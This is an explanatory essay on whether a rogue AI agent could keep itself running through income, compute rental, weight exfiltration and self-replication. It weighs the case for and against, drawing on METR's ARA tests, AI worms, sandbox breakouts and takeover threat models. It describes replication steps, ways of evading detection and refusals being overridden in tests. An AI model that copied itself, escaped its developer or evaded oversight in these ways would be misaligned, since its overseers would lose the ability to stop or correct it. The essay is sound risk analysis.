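# Whether a Rogue AI Could Sustain Itself Through Money-Making, Compute Rental and Self-Replication

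## What an AI system would need to keep itself running

A rogue AI is an AI agent that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator, and outside their control. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A developer can ordinarily switch off a misbehaving agent because it runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. AI safety researchers have asked whether an agent running somewhere else could pay for or seize the computers it needs, set up copies of itself, and replace the copies that people remove.

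Newspapers began covering the question in the summer of 2026, after agents in security tests hacked real companies over the internet. According to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the outlet that this was unlikely any time soon, partly because of hardware.

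### The parts of a running agent

An AI agent is built around a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer has to load this file into memory and calculate with it, a process called inference. A separate program, called the scaffold, has to turn the text into actions.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes how the model and scaffold work together. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes any reasoning it needs, then the action it proposes. The scaffold carries out that action, perhaps by running a command or opening a web page, and adds the action and its result to the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt back, so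 the model has the original goal and the history so far at every step. If the scaffold crashes, the agent stops, even though the model's weights are still on disk. One of METR's test tasks was therefore to write a script that restarts the scaffold whenever it stops.

The weights and the scaffold can be on different machines. In METR's tests, the scaffold sent requests over the internet to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the weights stayed on those companies' servers. An agent built this way could copy its scaffold to a hundred machines and still depend on one company, which could stop every copy by refusing its requests. To prevent this, the agent needs the weights on a machine that the developer does not control.

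A capable model needs a substantial machine to run on. The memory a model takes up is roughly the number of its weights multiplied by the bytes that store each one. GPT-J, a small open model that featured in another of METR's tasks, has six billion weights. At two bytes each they take up 12 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte before it does any work, so it needs a server with eight or more of the specialised chips (GPUs) found in data centres. Thickstun told Gulf News that today's strongest models "require massive data centers just to run them". This seems too strong for a single copy, since developers need whole data centres largely because they serve millions of people at once. But he also said that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host such models, and this still holds, because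 a terabyte-sized model will not fit on an ordinary office computer. An agent that runs on one therefore cannot simply spread from laptop to laptop as older computer worms did.

Someone also has to pay for the server and its electricity, or rent both by the hour. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) describes how the San Francisco public radio station looked into a freelance pitch from "Driel", an agent that described itself as days old. Driel came from iLands, a platform where agents earn tokens for small jobs, such as drafting a business plan or transcribing audio, and go dormant if they run out. In August 2026 the researcher Toby Ord had asked on X whether other people were also getting emails from AI agents claiming that they might die soon without help. The station's reporter found that the agents were not running out of tokens, and that faulty code was the likely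 cause of the claims. The platform invented the tokens, but they represent a real cost. Carl Brown, a software engineer interviewed by KALW, explained that an agent's program keeps prompting the model for the next step until the tokens are gone.

A rogue agent would have no platform behind it. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told Gulf News that once an agent has got onto outside hardware, there would be "no one to turn you off", because either the agent pays for the service itself or the people paying do not know it is there. An agent that pays needs a steady income and a provider willing to take its money, while one that runs at someone else's expense needs no income but lasts only until somebody looks closely at the bill.

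### Closed and open weights

How an agent could obtain a model's weights depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on guarded servers and sells access to the output. An agent running on such a model would have to exfiltrate the weights, which means reaching the file, copying perhaps a terabyte of data past security built to prevent this, and having a suitable machine ready to receive it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. The agent's download would look like any other, and the developer could not take back the copy afterwards.

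An agent running on a closed model might also rent a server, download an open-weight model and install its own scaffold and instructions there. The result would be a different model following the same instructions, and it would be only as capable as the open model allows. The change of model hardly matters to whether something could keep running outside human control, but the difference in capability might matter a great deal.

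### METR's definition of autonomous replication

The term that most of the later literature uses is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, which comes from METR's 2023 report. Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
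- set up its weights and scaffold on machines it has not used before, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to a different one.

The words "to the extent" make ARA a matter of degree. The word "all" makes it demanding, since an agent that writes excellent freelance code but cannot set up a server falls short, as does one that can do both but repeats the same failing command for ever. (The agents that METR built in 2023, from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, were by its own account far from ARA.)

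METR deliberately left escape off the list. A system can meet the definition without being able to exfiltrate its weights or otherwise get away from its developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked or been stolen, in which case the agent would not need to escape. Whoever held the weights could also fine-tune the model (train it further) to push it towards the limit of what it can do.

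This choice means that a test for ARA measures only whether a system could look after itself once its weights were loose. An open-weight model meets that condition from the day of release. For a closed model behind good security, the result overstates the danger, because the agent or a thief must first get the weights out, and how hard that is depends on the developer's security as much as on the model. There is still a good argument for assessing self-sufficiency separately from escape, because security can fail suddenly, and a developer that had relied on it would then want to know what the loose model could do. METR worried that if a model could do all four things, nobody could confidently put a limit on its abilities, since evaluators would have to allow for years of running time and for thousands or millions of copies, some of them writing better scaffolds or fine-tuning themselves.

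### Breaking in, breaking out and getting away

Press accounts of 2026 tend to group different kinds of event together. For example, Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* classes both "stealthy escapes and brazen break-ins" as loss-of-control episodes and sorts them by persona: the Burglar, the Impersonator, the Escape Artist. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) argues that without clearer distinctions people will talk past each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others. He distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. When he wrote in October 2026, the first two had happened, and he described the other two as hypothetical but perhaps near.

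Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone's system, through technical means or trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut estimates the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but judges it largely manageable. AI agents have now tried it too. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that two models being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project.

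An AI agent breaks out when it leaves an environment meant to contain it, such as the closed-off "sandbox" in which developers run risky tests. This is rarer than the headlines suggest. Mint points out that in many of the recent cases, the testers had given the models internet access, so the agents didn't need to break out. The exception it names is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face's servers.

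Even that attack was not a full escape under Sourbut's classification. An agent can reach the open internet and do harm there while all its reasoning still runs on its developer's hardware, so the developer can stop it by halting inference. Full escape would remove that option, and it has to come before nearly everything else considered here, unless the agent started from open or stolen weights. Insider infiltration, read naturally, means that the system stays inside an organisation that has let it in and misuses its access. Its host would pay its running costs and it would not need to earn or copy anything, so it raises a separate set of problems.

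### Ability and inclination

Several experts objected to calling the 2026 incidents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face attack "was asked to do something, and it did it". In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert argued more generally that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that an escape through poor containment does not show that an AI system chose to escape.

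Both are right about the distinction, but whether they are right about the word "rogue" depends on its meaning. If it implies a wish for freedom, nothing in the Hugging Face attack establishes that the agent had one. If it means acting outside the developer's control and against its intentions, an agent can go rogue while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, in a way nobody approved.

METR's tests measured only an agent's ability to replicate, meaning whether it could earn money, rent compute, copy itself and adapt if it tried. They did not measure its inclination to try. GPT-4 and Claude sometimes refused a task on ethical grounds. To keep these refusals from affecting the result, a human overseer replaced them with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one run, which called for a phishing email, Kinniment and colleagues overrode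 ten refusals, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

Whether a rogue AI could sustain itself is mainly a question of ability, and ability is worth examining first because people can supply the inclination. A person can instruct an agent to spread, or fine-tune an open-weight model until it no longer refuses, and a model's good behavior in its developer's tests doesn't protect against either. Inclination still matters, though, because keeping a population of copies running would take months of consistent effort. A model that refused one action in sixteen, with no overseer to rewrite the refusals, or that stopped pursuing the project after a week, would probably fail however skilled it was.

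### What "self-sustaining" means

An agent is self-sustaining if it can cover its running costs and replace its lost copies indefinitely, without willing human help. Willing help includes a hobbyist keeping the agent running out of affection or curiosity, but not customers buying its work or a company whose servers it uses without the company's knowledge.

To sustain themselves, the copies must earn enough money, or seize enough computing power, to cover what they cost to run. Whether they break even can be calculated once prices are known. New copies must also appear at least as fast as old ones disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the copies are lost each month because defenders or hosting companies remove them or their bills go unpaid. If the group sets up new copies at a rate of 15 per cent a month, it shrinks by 5 per cent monthly and halves in a little over a year.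 At 25 per cent, it doubles in about the same time. Fairly small changes in how quickly people find and remove copies could therefore determine whether the population grows or dies out.

Finally, the copies have to adapt to changing circumstances. An agent that relies on one stolen payment card lasts only until the bank cancels it, and one that spreads through a single software flaw stops spreading as owners install the fix. To keep running indefinitely, the copies have to find new sources of money or machines each time, while the people trying to stop them learn too.

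ARA is closely related to self-sufficiency, but it covers only an agent's abilities, whereas self-sufficiency also depends on the agent's surroundings. The same agent might sustain itself when computing power is cheap and fail after rents double. Self-sufficiency also doesn't require every ability on METR's list. A population of copies that ran entirely on seized machines could sustain itself without earning any money.

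## The case that a rogue AI could sustain itself

People who think a rogue AI could keep itself running argue mostly from things that already happen. Criminals make a living by taking over other people's computers, small firms rent servers and run AI models on them, and AI agents are getting better at both kinds of work. A rogue agent would have to combine these activities and keep doing them.

An early version of the argument came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post he wrote while at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Researchers at Palisade Research and Anthropic have since added experiments, and other writers have added scenarios. Put together, their case has five premises:

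1. Criminals or ordinary firms already carry out every step.
2. Once one agent succeeds, software can repeat the success at little cost.
3. Copies spread over many countries have no single off switch.
4. Open-weight models follow the best closed models by a matter of months.
5. Each step has become easier with every generation of models.

If all five hold, the argument goes, some agent will eventually cover its costs and spread faster than people can remove it.

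### The grounds for each premise

Segerie describes replication as a series of steps in which the agent opens an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, pays for a virtual machine, installs the weights there and starts the program. Software engineers do this all the time. Programs also have a long history of spreading by breaking into computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted by Futurism, pointed out that malware has been copying itself between machines for decades. He meant to play down the news that AI models had done so in an experiment, but his remark also supports the claim that a rogue AI could replicate, because self-copying programs have long found enough badly defended computers to spread. Humans do have advantages in these tasks, however, since someone who opens a cloud account usually has a name, a bank card and a phone number.

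A rogue AI could expand more easily than a criminal gang because it wouldn't have to find and train new people. Each copy could do whatever the original could as soon as it started. For Segerie, the economics come down to whether an agent can earn $1 an hour, continuously and by itself, if a GPU costs $1 an hour. If it can, he expects "something like an exponential process", probably followed by a plateau. But an agent that only covers its costs can't pay for new copies, so growth depends on its margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new copy needs a week's rent in advance, or $168. An agent earning $2 an hour would save that in a week. At $1.10 an hour, it would need 70 days, giving a bank or hosting company ten times as long to notice it.

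Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, worries most that a rogue AI might soon be impossible to stop because it could put copies on thousands of machines, Futurism reports. He gave this warning after AI models in Palisade's experiment copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable computers. Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view about small models spreading through household devices. In an October 2026 post, they predicted "a future awash with agents", some of them outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. One co-author, Daniel Freeman, put it more bluntly on X: "whatever we do, they're coming!" But the post also concedes that such a replicator might be slow, with a doubling time of days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating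 AI* (2026), which also reproduces Freeman's remarks.

Segerie goes further than either. He argues that people would already have shared the weights over file-sharing networks, that an agent could lie dormant on a private computer, and that shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities. The agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". This is convincing about the file, since nobody can recall a popular download. But weights on a disk do nothing until someone or something runs them. A population reduced to one machine would also have to find money and hosts again, and the defenders would by then know how it had spread the first time.

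An agent that starts from an open-weight model does not need to escape, so this route depends on how soon a sufficiently capable model is free to download. Of the open-weight models Anthropic tested for its October post, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole replication cycle, and it did so on a simplified network.

The most striking evidence is how quickly models have improved. Within 12 months, the success rate in Palisade's experiment rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These rates measure breaking into a computer and installing a copy, but not earning money or continuing to run. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's projection that small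 models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

### The replies to Segerie

Segerie also argued that once people cannot kill off a population of agents, selection will favour the copies that best preserve themselves, including any that play dead to avoid removal. He put the probability of a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent if agents become fully able to adapt and resist shutdown.

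A commenter on Segerie's post called this "just not a very compelling threat model", arguing that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. The commenter was more concerned about misaligned models that people deploy on sensitive work, and recalled that researchers had introduced ARA as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers.

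Others answered that agents skilled at hacking could steal the companies' progress, or seize more computing power than the companies own. Another commenter observed that an agent whose only goal is to clone itself doesn't need to keep up with anyone as long as it earns enough to cover its costs. I think this last answer is right about survival, and that much of the disagreement is about whether a population of outdated agents would matter, given that old computer viruses still circulate without threatening civilisation.

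There was also disagreement about how people would respond. One commenter was only about 60 per cent confident that humanity would react very cautiously, for instance by hunting down every autonomous AI.

According to the reply that bears most directly on survival, before any agent can support itself, companies will run profitable agents of their own, rent more and more servers for them, and let them set up new copies. Competition between these companies would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power behind it. A rogue agent selling the same work would then earn roughly what it spent and, by the arithmetic above, could not grow. This argument assumes honest work, so it applies only partly to an agent living on fraud or seized machines.

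### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The best-known attempt to estimate the size of a rogue AI population is Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), which branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, a developer in early 2026 builds the first model that can replicate itself, and an open release about six months later sets off the first wave of rogue AIs. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026, about a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they build systems to monitor computing power and target the most harmful agents first.

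The growth slows markedly. If the wave had begun with a thousand instances in June, the population would have had to double about every three weeks to reach 100,000 in November. The next tenfold increase takes roughly as long, so each doubling takes twice as long. By mid-2027 the population has not doubled again. Ånestrand expects such bottlenecks. In the comments on the scenario, he wrote that model size would limit the population to a few million at most. He had also written in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* that the early rogue AIs in his timeline were "too dumb to be a major concern".

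Ånestrand's count uses a looser meaning of "rogue" than the one given earlier. About 70 per cent of the November population exists to make money, and most of these agents pay part of it to the people or companies that launched them. Another 20 per cent are cyberwarfare agents that began with state resources. He calls them rogue because nobody can control them any more, though many still follow their original instructions. Far fewer than 100,000 would therefore be misaligned agents that started without willing human help.

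By mid-October 2026, nothing like this population had been found. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reported early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. In May, O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory in which a locally run language model had spread itself. The anonymous *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, which is weaker evidence, had by June recorded no lasting presence in the wild and no agent that had acquired new infrastructure on its own.

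NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of their test environments over several months, found a way to communicate, divided up the work and left information for later agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But she had in mind a takeover that started with the AI company, in which the agents would use the company's computers and would not need to support themselves outside. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during tests, but that the company said Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of these cases.

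A scenario describes one possible path, so a late start does not refute the general argument. The start may be late because no open-weight model was good enough yet, in which case the wave may only be delayed. Or a capable model may not be enough by itself, because agents also need money, hosts and someone willing to launch them.

### Personality self-replicators

All of this assumes that an agent takes a model with it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, considers agents that copy only their prompts and memory and keep using somebody else's model service. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a few text files define each agent, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality and values and is read at the start of every session. The files total about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's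 weights take up about a terabyte, twenty million times as much.

The post gives a harmless example of an agent copying itself. A user asks her agent to do this, and while she sleeps it uses her hosting account to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own text files to the server and starts the program. Two agents with the same personality are now running, and both send their requests to a commercial model. This becomes dangerous when the user stops paying attention or the agent runs somewhere she cannot reach.

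There are several reasons to expect this sooner than weight copying. The agent does not have to get past a developer's security, and it needs only an ordinary server, which some companies offer free. According to the post, the technical steps are well within the reach of early 2026 models. Evolution could also start earlier, because an agent can alter itself by editing a text file, and versions that happened to spread well would soon outnumber the rest. But the agent would have to pay to use the model unless it used someone else's account.

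Dependence on a model service also makes these agents easier to stop, because the model's provider can refuse their requests. Hosting companies can also close the agents' servers, and payment companies can cut off their money, as they could with any agent on a rented machine. In the discussion under the post, its writer argued that few companies then sold models good enough for long tasks, which gave those companies a powerful way to intervene. The writer put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20 per cent.

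Someone would first have to notice the agents, which look from outside like any other web application that calls a language model. The agents could also switch providers. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, a persona carried over to the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, though a model may show a recognisable personality and still be unable to manage a server. An agent that moves to an open-weight model on its own machine has escaped the provider's control, and the distinction between copying a personality and copying a model then largely disappears. The post compares the result to Emotet, a family of malware that police from eight countries acted against in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human criminals behind it, so the comparison fits best if people also help the agents.

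Unwillingness could hold models back more than lack of skill. One user in the discussion, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it was passive and constantly asked for permission. The user doubted that a leading commercial model would agree to spread itself maliciously, even if instructed to, but expected this to change in six to nine months, once open-weight models caught up and people could strip out their refusals.

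### Whether the premises add up

Most of the five premises are empirical, and some could stop being true. Open-weight models stay close to the frontier only while a handful of companies choose to release them. Tests with planted flaws measure how quickly attackers improve, but they leave out the fixes that owners of real computers make. Copies of an AI can easily repeat a method that works, but only until a bank, hosting company or software maker blocks it. The safest premise is that there is no single off switch, though many small ones may be enough if people use them quickly.

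A further difficulty is that the evidence comes from different systems, while the conclusion requires all of it to hold for a single system. The highest success rates in Palisade's experiment belong to closed models, whose weights are not publicly available. In Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.2 was too large for the target devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each one. The OpenAI agents that cooperated were running on OpenAI's computers. Even for a single system, the UK AISI, the government institute that tests models for replication skills, does not claim that success on every one of its component tasks guarantees end-to-end replication. The small models in Anthropic's experiment could manage many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

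Proponents point out that a rogue AI can try again after failing, which weakens the simple objection that errors compound over many steps. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps nine times in ten will complete all five in only 59 per cent of attempts. But even if only one attempt in twenty works, a hundred independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and every failed break-in or refused payment gives defenders something to look for.

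Repeated attempts also help a rogue AI get started more than they help it last. If a population has a 90 per cent chance each month of surviving threats such as software fixes, closed payment routes and police operations, its chance of lasting a year is 28 per cent. With a monthly chance of 99 per cent, it is 89 per cent. Short tests cannot distinguish these cases. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes checking whether an agent can keep itself running for a week, which it very probably could at either rate.

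## The case that it would fail or stay small

Skeptics disagree about how far a rogue AI would get. Some think no agent could get a first copy running on outside machines and keep it supplied. Others think an agent could do this, but that people would then remove copies faster than new ones appeared. A third group thinks a rogue AI could last for years but never grow large enough to matter.

The claims that a rogue AI could not start, would not last, or would stay small each need their own evidence. A laboratory test in which a model copies itself to another machine counts against the first claim, but it is little help in judging the second, since usually nobody in the laboratory is trying to remove the copy. Even an agent that had survived for a year might still be too small to matter.

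Public debate often conflates whether a rogue AI could start copying itself with whether it would become a serious threat, though someone can be fairly sure of the first and still doubt the second. When Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had run a model on cheap television boxes, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this did not amount to a security crisis. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* also quotes him as detecting a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He could accept that the model ran and still dispute how much the result mattered. A commenter on the forum post *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* put the chance that AI-driven worms would appear by the end of 2026 at 20 per cent, and the chance of seeing them in the wild by the end of 2027 at 80 per cent, but saw no existential risk in small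 models copying themselves.

### Capable models do not fit on easily seized machines

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Other security experts told Global News that models are too big to move efficiently and could not get enough computing power to operate independently.

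There may be few servers that are both large enough to hold a terabyte-sized model and badly protected. Such a server is valuable, and its owner could be renting it out by the hour, so somebody is likely to notice when it is busy with a stranger's work. Household gadgets are easy to take over because their owners rarely think about them. As AI work becomes more profitable, owners of large servers have more reason to guard them.

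Anthropic's experiment illustrates the difficulty, since GLM-5.2 had to work from a separate server. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the model has 744 billion weights and completed the sequence on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. None of the smaller open-weight models finished without its direction. The testers had given them a way to ask a larger model for help, but they made no meaningful use of it.

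The best reply is that many machines fall between a television box and a data centre in computing power. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over, so it needs no AI company's service. In fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm replicated to an average of 20.4 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Copies on weaker machines could use models running on seized machines with GPUs.

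This is good evidence that a rogue AI could start on a badly defended network. Guan and colleagues go further and conclude that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". The worm did supply its own computing power, but only for a week and on machines that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. That test was too short and too easy to show that the worm would last.

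The argument about size depends on whether the smallest open-weight model that can complete the whole sequence alone fits in the memory of common, poorly protected computers. The small models that managed many of the steps in Anthropic's tests had 30 billion weights or fewer. At half a byte per weight, a 30-billion-weight model takes up about 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. If one of these models becomes reliable at the whole sequence, this objection will be much weaker.

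### A running model is hard to hide

An ordinary computer worm can be smaller than a photograph and needs very little processing power. The model weights that Palisade's agents copied between machines took up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science. Copying that much data over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two and a half hours. Experts told the outlet that such a large transfer would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. The model also keeps the host's processors busy whenever it is working.

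Anthropic largely accepts this. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that an AI worm would be easier to detect the faster it spread, because infected devices would receive files of several gigabytes and exchange unusual traffic. If the copies spread half as fast to attract less attention, their losses must also fall by at least half, or the population is less likely to last than before.

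*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* acknowledges that the worms' demand for computing power and network traffic is very noticeable, but argues that a worm could grow more slowly to attract less attention. People also notice traffic only if they monitor it. A security professional in the online debate estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The estimate was based on experience with customers, who often call because they are already being hacked, though the professional said it allowed for this.

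The Toronto worm does not settle the matter, because its designers did not try to make it stealthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rates the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. A more informative test would put such a worm on a closed copy of a real company network, with the company's usual monitoring and a security team that did not know when it would arrive. If the team typically removed each copy before it made another, the sceptics would be right about networks of that kind.

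### Defenders need to break only one link

An agent that rents its computers depends on banks and hosting companies, and any one of these, or the police, can cut it off. One participant in the debate on Segerie's post thought crime by AI agents would be hard to stop, but preventing them from paying for compute would be relatively easy. Gedeon, who was planning further work on the subject with Segerie, suggested that identity checks at every provider were feasible and would slow an agent considerably at the start.

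Defenders have the advantage if the agent cannot replace what it loses. Suppose it depends on a source of income, a way to pay, a host and a working method of setting up copies, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given month. The chance that all four survive is then 66 per cent for one month and below 1 per cent for a year.

An agent that seizes machines doesn't have to deal with banks, but it still needs a way to spread from one machine to the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, ordinary measures such as installing security fixes, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into separate parts would block the Toronto worm's paths. Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's variety is also a defence,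 because attackers have "no single operating system to compromise".

But a population that has spread may have no single off switch, as Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, also told Global News. Breaking a link removes only the copies that depend on it, and the others may be able to find a substitute.

The history of botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely, supports both sides. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes how American authorities dismantled one botnet and, in August 2025, charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with using it. But criminals soon used up to 95,000 of its machines in new attacks. Google dismantled another botnet, made up of Android television devices, only after it had grown from 74,000 machines in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025. Defenders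 can shut down a botnet, but this may take years and leave the machines vulnerable, and a rogue AI would also have no human operator to arrest.

It would support the sceptics if a population of AI copies lost its payment accounts or its main way of spreading in a takedown and failed to recover within a few months. If the population repeatedly returned to its former size by different means, the argument that breaking one link is enough to stop it would be wrong.

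### Criminals and firms would have better models

A commenter on another forum argued that competition would hold a rogue AI back. Somebody who had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, because nobody else had anything close. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 in 2026 would lose to rivals with the same idea and far better models. A rogue AI running on an open-weight model would face the same problem as the 2026 business. Firms could use stronger models for the same work, buy computing power in bulk and sign contracts in their own names.

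A rogue AI would also have to compete with criminals for vulnerable computers. Jacobs quotes the Google engineer Damian Menscher, who said that criminal operators moved to take over the machines freed from the dismantled botnet "as fast as possible". A rival botnet called Aisuru captured more than a quarter of them. A rogue AI would also be competing with people who use AI, and Watkins expects those people to be the nearer danger. They can have an agent do the technical work while they supply the bank accounts and the plan, so the agent never has to support itself.

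If developers use their strongest models to find and fix software flaws, the easiest ones will be gone before a weaker model can exploit them. For this reason, one sceptic predicted that worms running on small models would get only the little computing power that nobody else valued.

The other side replies that an AI worm only has to be good at spreading, not better than its rivals at everything. It also steals its computing power, while defenders have to pay for theirs. And a fix protects only those who install it. In an interview with CBS News, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute compared rogue agents to an invasive species: "It can displace what is there natively."

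The argument from competition is weaker for theft than for paid work, because the owner of a badly protected computer doesn't choose who breaks into it the way a customer chooses whom to hire. Testers could measure how much weaker by having a strong current model fix the security flaws in a realistic network, then having an open-weight model from a year earlier attack it. If the older model could still break into many machines, giving defenders better models would not be enough to deprive a rogue AI of resources.

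### A surviving population would have little compute

John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told CBS News that advanced chips are in short supply and governments restrict their distribution and export. AI agents would need human help to greatly increase their access to these chips. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, said criminals face the same limit, since they would need dedicated computing resources for long enough to become a danger on this scale.

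Even some people who expect rogue agents to survive think they would stay small. One participant in the debate on Segerie's post argued that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. But he did not claim that they could get 5 per cent of all GPUs, and he thought people could keep most of the supply from them. A later sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI inference, and that they would not improve on the best models.

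A population of rogue agents could grow while its share of the world's AI compute shrank. If the agents began with 1 per cent of that compute and doubled their amount each year while the world total tripled each year, after three years they would have eight times as much compute, but their share would have fallen to about 0.3 per cent.

This is a good reason to doubt that a rogue population could overpower everyone else, but it does not rule out serious damage, which takes far less computing power. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". *Personality Self-Replicators* likewise describes its agents as "not a likely existential threat", but predicts that they will cause harm in the way computer viruses do.

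If governments made the leading companies slow down, rogue agents might keep improving and narrow the gap. Sceptics answer that a world able to enforce such a slowdown could restrict rogue agents too, though rogue agents, unlike companies, may not have known addresses and employees.

Gedeon thought much depended on whether the agents' abilities would level off or keep growing, and could imagine many cases in which they stagnated. If investigators found a population of these agents, they would want to know whether its computing power was growing faster than the world's supply, and whether later copies were more capable than the first.

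### Leaving or staying inside the data centre

Some sceptics think this whole discussion is misdirected, because an AI system that wanted computing power would do better to stay where it was. The comparison between staying and leaving comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay by Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The essay defines a "rogue deployment" as any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures, whether inside the developer's own data centre or elsewhere on exfiltrated weights.

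An agent that stays where it is does not have to exfiltrate anything, and it already runs on machines built for the purpose. Redwood Research describes possibilities ranging from an agent that diverts a little computing time from another task to one that secretly controls most of a data centre. Even the largest population of rogue agents that most sceptics imagine would struggle to assemble that much computing power on rented or stolen machines.

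An agent that stays in the developer's data centre is at a great disadvantage because the developer knows where the centre is and can shut it all down, though at a high cost. Copies scattered over the internet have less computing power, but the developer cannot shut them all down this way. Redwood Research nevertheless suspects that an agent that stays may be the bigger problem, mainly because developers could make exfiltration difficult with simple measures, such as limiting how much data can leave the data centre.

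This weakens the case for treating escape as the main danger from closed models, but it has little bearing on open-weight models. An agent could also do both, misusing its developer's computers first and trying to leave later.

The risk from the internal route depends on whether developers can account for everything running on their own machines. An audit would be evidence that they can if it traced every running copy of a model to an approved task and reliably found unapproved copies planted by testers. The events at OpenAI in 2026 are not encouraging, since the agents that got out of their test environments were running on the company's own computers.

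## METR's tests of autonomous replication

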